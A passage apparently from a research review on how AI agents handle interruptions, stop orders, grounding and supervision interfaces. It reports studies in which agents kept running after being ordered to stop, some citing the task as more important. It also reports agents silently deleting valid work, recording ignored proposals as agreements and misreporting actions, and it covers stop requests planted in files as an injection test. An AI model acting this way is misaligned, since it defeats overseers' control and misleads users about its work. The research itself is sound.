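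The paper reports that large models do better when interrupted late and smaller ones when interrupted early, but this claim is less reliable. The table behind it has identical rows for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, and for Qwen and Mistral at one. It also lists 28% for Haiku at the 60% mark, where the main results imply 38%.

The interruptions were fairly mild. By default, a task allowed at most 30 model calls, and the scripted messages came at a set point. Real users step in when something looks wrong, and they may describe the problem badly. Zou and colleagues also designed the messages never to invalidate progress already made, so no user asked an agent to cancel an order it had just placed. The closest an agent came to undoing work was correcting a page. In one map task, a user changed the starting point of a journey after the agent had already entered one. In an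 unsuccessful run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported travel times from the wrong place.

### Failure to adapt or a hard task?

InterruptBench has no runs in which the agent knew the full request from the start, so it is unclear whether Opus failed 73 tasks either way because it could not adapt or because they were too hard for it. Such runs would have needed no new material, because the full request is the original task. Opus finished at almost the same level for all three kinds of change, although the first requests were flawed in quite different ways. That could be because the difficulty of the underlying tasks set the limit, or because the three changes were about equally hard to adapt to.

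Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, ran this comparison for coding. Twelve models attempted 61 tasks. They finished 40.3% of the tasks when they had all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the simulated user also reported failures. GPT-6 Astra went from 59.0% to 68.9% to 72.1%. Learning the full request late therefore does not always hurt performance. But the staged runs gave the agent more turns, and the evaluator left out any later request the code already satisfied, so the agent also learned from each new message what was still missing. The requests also arrived after the agent had finished a turn, which is easier to handle than a change in the middle of one.

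Even there, 11.4% of the requirements that had already passed had stopped working when the evaluators rechecked them. When a stage failed its checks, agents got everything working within two rounds of correction only 15.4% of the time. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), in which a simulated user reveals and revises requirements over a coding session, also reports that agents forget requirements as feedback accumulates.

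Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested changes that arrive during the work. They saved an agent's state partway through a coding task and resumed it twice from the same point, once with a change and once without. All 17 systems did worse with the change, including several released since spring 2026:

| System | Success without the change | Success with the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% |
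| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 13% |

This design rules out one explanation that InterruptBench leaves open, because the unchanged run shows how often the agent could finish the original task from that point. The unchanged run doesn't show whether the agent could have done the *changed* task if it had known about the change from the start. Scoring was also stricter after a change, because the agent had to pass extra checks, such as having looked at the current state again before finishing.

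Only three of the 12 kinds of change concern what the agent is asked to do: a newly disclosed requirement, corrective feedback and a revised goal. The rest alter the code, the tools or the evidence the agent relies on. When a new requirement was disclosed, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero on a measure that normally requires both runs to succeed, and the best, Fable 5.1, scored 16%. Some agents did much better when a user had edited the code directly, with Fable 5.1 scoring 61% and Kimi K3 scoring 64%. *SWE-Touch* (2026) also tests this kind of change.

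The strongest systems did worse on late changes than on early ones. On the same measure, Astra scored 20 percentage points lower for changes near the end of the schedule than for those near the beginning, and Fable 5.1 scored 15 points lower. Zou and colleagues reported the opposite for large models, though on different tasks and with less reliable figures.

One follow-up experiment suggests that the old conversation makes it harder for an agent to adapt to a change. With five of the systems, Huang and colleagues added a notice of the change, then a fresh view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. The last step helped most in four of the five. Together, the three steps raised scores by six to nine points, although the final scores were still only 11% to 18%. This gives users some reason to start a new conversation, with a clear account of what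 has changed, when an agent keeps returning to the old plan. However, the agent then also loses anything in the old conversation that still applied.

An agent can also damage valid work while following the latest instruction. In one case, a collaborator added a programming interface while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the interface at first, then deleted it while finishing the fix. All 39 original tests passed, so a user who relied on them would not have noticed the deletion.

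### Interrupting a model while it reasons

The tests described so far insert a message between an agent's actions. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted one into the model's reasoning. They recorded how long a model reasoned about a maths or programming problem, cut the reasoning off between 10% and 90% of that length, added new text and let the model continue. The main results come from three fairly small open-weight models, because the interfaces to most commercial models don't let outsiders intervene during the reasoning.

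The researchers tried three kinds of interruption. When they forced a model to answer at once, it often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times its normal length on hard problems. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in the code's comments. When they asked a model to hurry, it sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%.

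Corrections to the problem reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they came late. The comparison is sound here because the corrected problem is equivalent to the original, which the models had solved without interruption. In about 80% of the new errors, the model's reasoning included doubts about the correction or continued from the old version. In one problem, a jury's scores originally started at 0, and the user then changed this to 1. The model went back to the original wording and began weighing it against the correction, even though it had standing instructions that updates might come.

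As a simple partial remedy, Wu and colleagues added a sentence after the correction, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the problem on two easier sets of maths questions and reduced it on competition maths and programming. In most cases, continuing also took less reasoning than starting again. But a harness that adds this sentence after every message would also mark a false instruction hidden in a web page as verified, so the harness has to check where each message came from.

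### Telling an agent to stop

A harness can enforce a command to stop, but many stop requests reach the model only as text, which it may not follow.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents would halt when ordered to partway through a routine server check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation they always mentioned it, but only after running the remaining commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the order in the command output. In a further test with six models, agents stopped on request 23% of the time, while a harness that ended the loop when it detected the order worked in all 120 trials. As Munirathinam acknowledges, the harness result follows from the design, but the trials confirm that the mechanism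 worked with six real models.

Those models are old, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones by inserting a stop request into recorded work, in 63,000 tests. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check a digital signature that proved the request was genuine. Overall, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions.

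The signature check seems to matter a great deal. In separate runs, the researchers delivered the same requests as plain text with no way to verify them. They also hid stop requests in files and query results, where an agent ought to ignore them. The command-line results were:

| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
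| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When models couldn't verify stop requests, those that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for planted ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests and almost a quarter of the genuine ones, but it stopped for every genuine request once it could verify them. Verification may not explain all of the improvement, since the runs with verification also gave the agent a defined action for stopping and explicit instructions about it.

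Some failures had causes other than doubts about authority. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the responses that failed to stop came after the harness had confirmed the signature. The most common reason given in those responses was that the task came first. Some of the others look like mistakes in using the controls, since the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. The wording of a request also had an effect. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", after being told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop.

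Biyani and colleagues scored the model's decision to stop. For the two benchmark sets, they replayed recorded histories without running any commands. Neither they nor Munirathinam tested a pause, in which an agent has to wait, take in what has changed and resume from the right place.

Stopping the model may not stop everything it has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) presents a checklist for harnesses, based partly on faults Joshi found while building his own. Its item on stopping includes a rule that after a person presses Stop, the harness should start no new tools and send no new requests to the model. Joshi's harness passed his tests of that rule but failed the item as a whole, one of 14 failures on a 30-item list that he scored himself. He also describes a command that keeps running after the harness has discarded the reply that launched it, so the model never receives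 the command's identifier. The agent could then look idle to the user while the command kept changing files.

Stopping an agent also leaves its earlier effects in place, and agents deal with these poorly. In one SWE-Shift case, a cancellation arrived after the agent's work had already affected something outside the workspace. The agent reversed that effect but failed the check that it had preserved the rest of the workspace. Of the 17 systems, 13 scored zero on changes of this kind, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 22%, even though Huang and colleagues included only changes that an agent could recover from with its own tools. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that tidies a folder and silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. Without a backup, the most useful thing the agent can do afterwards is tell the user which files are gone.

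## Experiments on common ground with language models

Users would have to redirect agents less often if agents first checked what users meant. People do this constantly in conversation. Researchers have measured how often language models do it by counting grounding acts, which build, confirm or repair shared understanding.

### How often models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three of these acts. A clarification asks what the other person meant. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals that the listener has understood. A follow-up question asks for more about something the listener already understands. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser,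 GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both versions.

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. People giving emotional support asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and clarified in 3%, compared with 11% and 0% for the model. When the model did produce a grounding act, it rarely came where the person had put one. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match), was about 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications. Two people working from the same support conversations reached only about 0.38, so there is often no single right moment to ask.

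Shaikh and colleagues suspected preference training, which trains a model towards the responses that raters preferred. They first trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to imitate example conversations, which had no clear effect on its agreement with people. During the preference training that followed, agreement fell steadily for all three acts. One possible reason is that 13.8% of the preferred responses in the training data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who sees only one reply may prefer an answer over a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer later.

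Preference training affected the two model families differently, so the result is less simple than the common reading that it stops models from asking. After preference training, the Mistral model acknowledged in 19% of its messages, up from 12%, and clarified slightly more often, but it did these things in places that matched people's less well. In the second family, both the frequency and the match fell. Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more did not solve the problem either. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, far more than people did, and its clarifications still came in the wrong places.

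### Breakdowns in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% of their turns with a human assistant. In the ChatGPT logs, returning users began 10.7% of their sessions by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

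In the study, the models and the people who played the assistant each clarified in 2% of their turns. The best-known finding, that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, compares the models with their users, who clarified in 6% of turns. It therefore doesn't show that a model asks less than a person would in the same job. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants, which is a clearer difference. A long answer that covers several readings of a request can partly replace a question, but the user has to read it all.

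Problems with understanding also tended to recur in the ChatGPT logs. About 12% of users' opening messages showed such a problem, but after one such message the chance that the next would too was 30%. The researchers describe this as early failures leading to later ones. Some requests may also be hard to get across, which would produce the same pattern.

They then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from these logs. Depending on the request, the model should clarify, ask a follow-up question or just answer. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. Some of the labels are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labelled as needing clarification, but many people who type it would be content with a list of causes.

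### Do newer agents ask the right questions?

All of those models are now old. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played the user. It was given one of 44 profiles, such as a retired person with little technical experience, and rewrote each task in that person's words. The rewritten request could leave out a requirement, which the agent could recover by asking. It could ask up to five questions per task.

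Average task completion fell from 69% with the original wording to 44% with the rewritten requests. The agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four rewritten requests, and only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement that the rewritten request left out. The other questions may still have been reasonable, since an agent can have good reason to ask for permission or about a preference.

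Better questions would have prevented only some of the losses. In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got a requirement wrong. In another 11%, the user had told the agent to stop before a certain step, such as sending an offer, and the automatic checker counted the missing step as a failure. Neither requiring Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile recovered the lost performance.

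An agent could do well on a test that counted only missed questions by asking about everything, so several benchmarks also measure unnecessary questions. *LHAW* (2026) flags repeated questions, questions that the task description already answers, and runs in which three or more questions bring too little improvement. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives the same system complete and incomplete versions of a task, so its questions about the complete version indicate how often it asks unnecessarily. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), models tested on LHAW's 285 incomplete tasks differed widely in how they sought clarification.

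Asking more questions doesn't reliably help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, while the burden on the user grew. Training can improve a model's decisions about whether to ask. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and complete. Other methods that asked about as often were much less accurate. However, this test covers a single decision before the work starts, and an agent may not discover that something is missing until an hour into the work.

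An agent can also respond acceptably without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing a gap. Stating an assumption is often better than asking when the user is away and the work is easy to redo, but it is a poor choice before the agent sends an email.

### A puzzle for a person and a model

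Counting a model's questions shows whether it tries to establish common ground, but not whether the two parties reach it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapts a puzzle that psychologists had used with pairs of people. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and cannot see the target. They have to agree by text chat on which pieces to use and where to put them.

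The study paired each of 40 adults in the UK with GPT-4.1. Half the participants were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board with each message from the Worker, and in the rest the Helper never saw the board. Each of the four combinations of role and board visibility had ten participants. After a practice round, each pair had up to five minutes for each of four puzzles, which reused the same pieces in new arrangements so that the pair could develop names for the pieces.

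The researchers recorded whether the final pattern matched the target exactly, how many words and messages the pair used, and how each partner referred to the pieces. GPT-5.2 labelled each message as presenting a piece, clarifying, repairing or accepting. They compared the results with what studies of human pairs had led them to expect:

| Expected from human pairs | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Pairs solve more puzzles when the Helper sees the board | Confirmed |
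| Pairs make fewer errors with practice | No significant improvement, with or without the view |
| Pairs write more when the Helper can't see the board | No significant difference |
| Pairs clarify and repair more when the Helper can't see the board | When the person was the Helper, they did so significantly less |
| Pairs settle on short shared names for pieces | People shortened their descriptions, but the model kept using long ones |

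The fourth result matters most for anyone working with an agent that works out of sight. Human pairs check more when they can't see the work, but the pairs of a person and a model checked less and also solved fewer puzzles. In one chat log, a participant asked the model "is that right?" and it replied that it could not see the board, then went on to the next piece. Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stopped asking because the model did not build on the answers. In another session, a participant corrected the way a piece was facing and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

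The model's software gave each piece a number. When these numbers appeared in the model's output, participants began to use them too, writing "put ID0 on 0,0". This is a shared convention of a sort, but the participants did the adapting and had to remember or look up the numbers.

The study did not test human pairs, so its comparisons rely on older experiments, some of which used speech, which makes it easier to check understanding. It also tested only one model, which was already dated. The authors expect other models and interfaces to give different results, so the benchmark is likely to remain useful for longer than these findings.

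### What happens over hours and between sessions

Puzzles and short dialogues leave out much of what makes hours of agent work hard to follow. Each puzzle lasted a few minutes, the target never changed, and both partners were present throughout. The Worker could correct a misplaced piece without penalty. RIFTS scores only the model's first reply. Over hundreds of steps, a question the agent fails to ask at the start can affect much of the later work. The short tests may also exaggerate the need to ask, because the Worker could learn the target only from the Helper, whereas a coding agent can often find the answer in the files.

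Long tasks erode common ground in three ways that short ones don't: the harness compresses or drops the history, the person misses intermediate steps, and a new session may start without the history. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the first and third. In one example, an assistant suggests that from now on it should decline sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version of the history the user agrees, and in the other she moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask her in the second.

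The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind into simulated histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. For the main score, an agent had to act correctly in both versions of a scenario, so one that always acted or always asked would get zero. They tested smaller models from four developers. With no history, the agents scored between 0% and 10%, as expected, since the two versions then look identical. With the complete history, they scored between 3% and 14%. With four memory systems, which condense past conversations and retrieve the parts that seem relevant, they scored between 0% and 23%.

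Chen and colleagues traced where the information about the user's response went missing. The table shows the share of errors at each stage:

| What the agent had | Lost when writing the memory | Stored but not retrieved | Available, but the agent acted wrongly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
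| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

Compression therefore destroys common ground, but keeping the whole conversation would not be enough to preserve it. Even an agent with access to all of it usually failed to distinguish a proposal the user had accepted from one she had ignored. Adding the text of past proposals to a memory system, without recording the user's response, often made the agent worse at this. With one model and Mem0, the addition raised the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out from 26% to 53%.

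An agent's memory can also contain an agreement that was never made. The researchers tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two of the models. When the agents stored an unanswered proposal, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases. The next session then starts with an instruction that nobody gave, and the user doesn't know to withdraw it. These results come from small models and artificial histories, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents. An old history can also make it harder for an agent to adjust. In the SWE-Shift experiment, removing the earlier conversation helped agents adapt to a change.

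None of these experiments tested whether people could say what an agent had done while they were away. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle in which the Helper couldn't see the board. A user who returns to an agent after an hour is in a similar position, but has missed hundreds of steps instead of a few moves.

### Dialogue as part of the plan

İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, argue that such failures come partly from how developers design agents. In most designs, the agent plans internally and uses language to take instructions and report results. İnan and colleagues want conversation to be part of the planning. In their example, one agent tells another to schedule a meeting "for 2 PM" and the other replies "Confirmed". Each does its own part correctly, but the meeting fails because neither checked that they were in the same time zone.

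Like Clark and Brennan, they accept that people will leave things vague, so they want agents to get better at repair. They make three main recommendations. An agent should choose between asking and acting by comparing the value of each, and should ask when its uncertainty about the user's intention passes a threshold. It should keep its private inferences separate from what both parties have accepted. Evaluators should measure whether an agent pointed out ambiguities before acting, as well as whether it finished the task.

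This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its first recommendation depends on the agent estimating its own uncertainty reasonably well, but an agent that has misread a request may not be uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested something close to the second recommendation. Their Grounding Layer keeps a ledger of who proposed each arrangement, whether the other party accepted it and where it applies. Before a consequential action, it checks the ledger and, if necessary, the original conversation.

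With the complete history available, the layer raised the main score from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek's model and from 13% to 49% for Qwen's. Some improvement was likely because the layer enforces much the same rule that the benchmark scores. A fairer comparison was with a version that had the same rules and access to the conversation but no ledger. When both versions used MemOS, the ledger raised DeepSeek's score from 27% to 44% but made no significant difference for Qwen. The checks seem to account for much of the benefit.

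Such a ledger would be harder to keep in real conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT logs, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and did not respond at all to another 24%. The agents they tested treated these two cases much alike. People often accept a proposal just by taking the next step, as Clark and Brennan observed, so an agent that waited for an explicit "yes" would ask many needless questions. A ledger could record finer distinctions, such as the nine degrees of grounding that Jokinen and Traum (2026) list in the lecture slides *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, which range from material that nobody has introduced to material that the listener has repeated back and acknowledged.

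### Agents that slow a discussion down

Partners can also agree too soon, or believe they agree when they don't. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, trained agents to add "friction", meaning questions that interrupt a discussion and expose diverging or unexamined beliefs. One of their tasks is a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the group must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose the 4, which can't disprove the rule. A friction agent might ask what turning over the 4 would reveal about vowels.

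The difficulty in training such an agent is that it doesn't control what its question does. The others may resist the question or take it to mean something else. Nath and colleagues express this as

P(a | s) = Σ π_I(a′ | s) × π_C(a | s, a′), summed over all a′

Here s is the state of the discussion, a′ is the intervention that the friction agent chooses, and a is the one that takes effect. π_I is the probability that the agent chooses a′, and π_C is the probability that the collaborators turn a′ into a. The researchers prove that common forms of preference training find the best strategy only if every intervention takes effect unchanged. An agent could therefore do well in training but poorly with partners who reinterpret what it says.

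They trained versions of a small Llama model with six methods, one of which, FAAF, was designed for friction. In the card task, groups with the FAAF agent reached 49% on the strict measure of accuracy, compared with 42% for the next best method. When instructions made the collaborators alter the interventions, the figures were 53% and 47%. In a second task, about working out the weights of blocks, FAAF groups under the same instructions reached 8.3 shared beliefs on average, compared with 5.8 for the next best method. Without those instructions, two other methods produced more shared beliefs than FAAF in the second task, and some methods led to fewer errors.

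All the collaborators were copies of GPT-4o playing a role, and every group had some kind of intervention agent. The experiment can therefore rank training methods, but it can't show that friction is better than leaving a group alone, or that it works on people. In the sample dialogue, the agent also questions the correct choice of 7. The simulated partner defends it, but a less confident person might give it up. The reported measures cover accuracy, agreement and changes of mind, but not the time the extra questions took, which is the drawback a user would notice first.

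## Interfaces for supervising agents, tested with users

A question or warning from an agent is useful only if the person sees it in time and can respond. Both depend on the interface, so some designers have tried to make its displays and controls meet the requirements of joint activity.

### Twelve communication problems

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, listed the problems that such an interface has to handle. They drew on Clark and Brennan's account of grounding and on their own experience of building agents, mostly at Microsoft. The list has three groups:

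| What the agent must tell the user | What the user must tell the agent | What affects both |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | What it should achieve | How the user can verify its behaviour |
| What it is about to do | Which preferences it should respect | How it can behave consistently |
| What it is doing now | What it should do differently next time | How much detail is appropriate |
| Whether there were side effects | | Which past interactions matter now |
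| Whether it achieved the goal | | |

Telling users what an agent can do is difficult. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves, it plotted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but not from the command line where it ran its code, so a notice that it had web access would have been true but misleading.

Side effects are a separate item on the list because an agent can achieve the goal and also do something else. For example, an agent might book a flight but also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better price.

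As with the ten challenges of 2004, solving one problem can make another worse. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages someone's social media accounts and sends a notification about every draft and schedule change. The agent moves a post to the day of a sensitive industry event, but the user misses the notification among dozens of others, and the post causes a backlash. The catalogue doesn't establish how often any of these problems occurs, so designers can't use it to decide which to solve first.

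### Agreeing on a plan

Several of the problems are cheapest to solve before the agent starts. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Its planning stage goes as follows:

1. The model judges whether the request is clear, and asks a question if it isn't.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language.
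3. The user edits the steps directly or asks for changes in the chat.
4. The agent starts carrying out the plan once the user accepts it.

Suppose a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. The request was clear, so the agent had no reason to ask about it, but the user can see from the plan that the agent doesn't know where the official charger is sold. Plan editing therefore supports common ground as well as predictability and directability.

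When a user and an agent plan together, the user has to read the plan before any work happens, and doing so may settle little. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues ran, the median plan had only two steps. A plan that short is quick to check, but it leaves most of the agent's decisions unstated. Planning together also may not help people judge an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust.

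*Cocoa* (2024) describes a document editor for researchers. The user highlights a question in a project document, chooses one of several proposed plans, and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. The design followed interviews with PhD students, who wanted help searching the literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said of reading and tinkering that "the process is as helpful as the final result".

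In Cocoa, a step the user keeps for herself also works as a planned pause. The agent can run its own steps without stopping until it reaches hers, and then it waits. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them, and she has to read the new ones.

### Showing progress and asking for approval

While Magentic-UI works, it shows a progress bar over the steps of the plan, a live view of the browser and a text record of each action. It collapses each step's record once the step is complete. If the model revises the plan, Magentic-UI sends the new version to the user for approval. A list at the side marks which tasks are waiting for the user's input, so that people can leave several running.

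These displays support observability, and glancing at the progress bar takes almost no effort. But the bar moves when the model judges that a step is complete, so it can show steady progress on work that has gone wrong. To find that out, users have to open the steps and read the record.

For approvals, Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could reverse them. The developer labels each type of action in advance:

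- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling a page. The action runs.
- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A second language model looks at the particular click and decides whether to ask the user.

When a second model decides which clicks need the user's approval, the user has a veto, a basic form of directability, and is interrupted far less often than if asked about everything. This relies on the second model's accuracy, because the user never sees a click that it wrongly considers harmless.

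Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people, all with some experience of agents, use the system for an hour. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than were needed. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change. Four wanted a third option besides accepting or rejecting an action, so they could say what to do instead. An hour is too short to show whether people would still read the approval requests after weeks of use.

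### Taking over and sending guidance

Magentic-UI's interface includes a browser, and the agent gives up control as soon as the user starts to act in that browser. The user can type a password, pick a different seat on a shuttle bus or solve a CAPTCHA, and then let the agent continue. This is more flexible than the all-or-nothing cockpit designs that Woods and Sarter criticised.

Taking over requires the user's full attention throughout. Handing back also takes effort, because the interface prompts the user to tell the agent about any changes. The agent can look at the page again, but the page may not show why the user chose that seat.

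Guiding the agent during a run takes less effort, since the user only has to pause it and type. This improves directability to the extent that the agent acts on the message. Ten of the 12 participants changed some part of the plan while Magentic-UI was working, with mixed success. One complained that "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of that instruction through informal use, and say they have no reliable way to tell when an interruption is justified. Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified, and two wanted several questions at once rather than spread over the run.

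*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets a user and an agent work together without taking turns. They share a workspace, such as a text editor or a data notebook, and either can change it or send a message at any time. The software notifies the agent when the shared work changes, when a message arrives, or when nothing has happened for a while. The user can therefore correct a paragraph without pausing the agent or describing the correction. This helps maintain common ground, but the user has to keep up with a document that may change while she reads it.

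### Returning to an earlier step

People often discover a mistake several steps after the agent made it. Four of the 12 Magentic-UI participants asked to go back to a completed step, change it and run the task again from there. Cocoa already lets users edit and rerun a completed step, and the agent then redoes the rest of the plan with the new result. Users can also correct a step's output before the agent uses it, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from search results.

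This kind of directability could reduce the need for approvals, since an error matters less if the user can undo it. The user still has to find the step where the error began and recheck every later step, because the model may make different choices when it reruns them.

Cocoa's steps search for papers and write summaries, and repeating a search does no damage. Returning to an earlier point is harder when an agent changes things, because a saved conversation is not enough. In the customer-database example, going back to the point before the merge also requires a copy of the database from that moment. If the software restores only the conversation, the agent will have no record of the merge, but the data will still be merged. The agent and the manager would then disagree about the state of the work without either having been told.

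Commercial products have offered several of these controls. According to Mozannar and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot Workspace had editable plans, and OpenAI's Deep Research asked clarifying questions before it started. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that OpenAI's Operator let users take control of its browser. Several coding assistants also accept messages while they work. Only an experiment can establish whether people supervise agents better with these features.

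### Tests with simulated users

The largest improvement reported for Magentic-UI came from a test in which a language model took the place of the human user. Mozannar and colleagues ran the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web searches, files and code. The model commented on the plan, helped when the agent asked, and supplied an answer if the agent finished without one.

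Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each task. In the last case, it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that even light human feedback can help a great deal.

However, the simulated user with the plan also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, and these plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers had adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving answers away, but in these tasks its job was to answer. If most of its answers were right, they could account for most of the 21.6-point improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of a well-informed helper than of the value of the interface. The researchers call the result a lower bound because real users can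 step in at any time, but real users also get distracted and rarely have a written solution at hand.

Shao and colleagues used both simulated and real users, with models from 2024. In the simulated tests, agents planned trips, wrote summaries of related research and analysed tables of data. A model with some hidden knowledge of what was wanted acted as the user. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Task | Delivered, alone | Delivered, with user | Score, alone | Score, with user |
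|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans | 87% | 75% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Related research | 96% | 98% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Data analysis | 99% | 93% | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The scores cover only work delivered within a step limit. For travel plans, the agent did better work with a user but finished less often. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, the average is about 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.48 with a user. In data analysis, the basic collaborative agent did worse on both measures.

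Real users were more favourable. They preferred the best collaborative agent's work to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related research. Even so, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real cases and failures of situational awareness in 40%. Users' preferences are a sensible test of a travel plan, since much of its quality depends on what the traveller likes, but a weaker test of data analysis, where a user may prefer a result without knowing it is wrong.

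### Do supervisors notice errors?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues addressed this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised Magentic-UI on three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The tasks and several quotations match those in the Magentic-UI paper, so the participants are almost certainly the same 12 people.

The easiest task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, and only one of nine completed attempts went wrong. In that attempt, the participant had also asked for side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. When the task was to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, five of ten attempts were wrong.

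In the third task, participants wanted to know how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct figure. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Two participants noticed that, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

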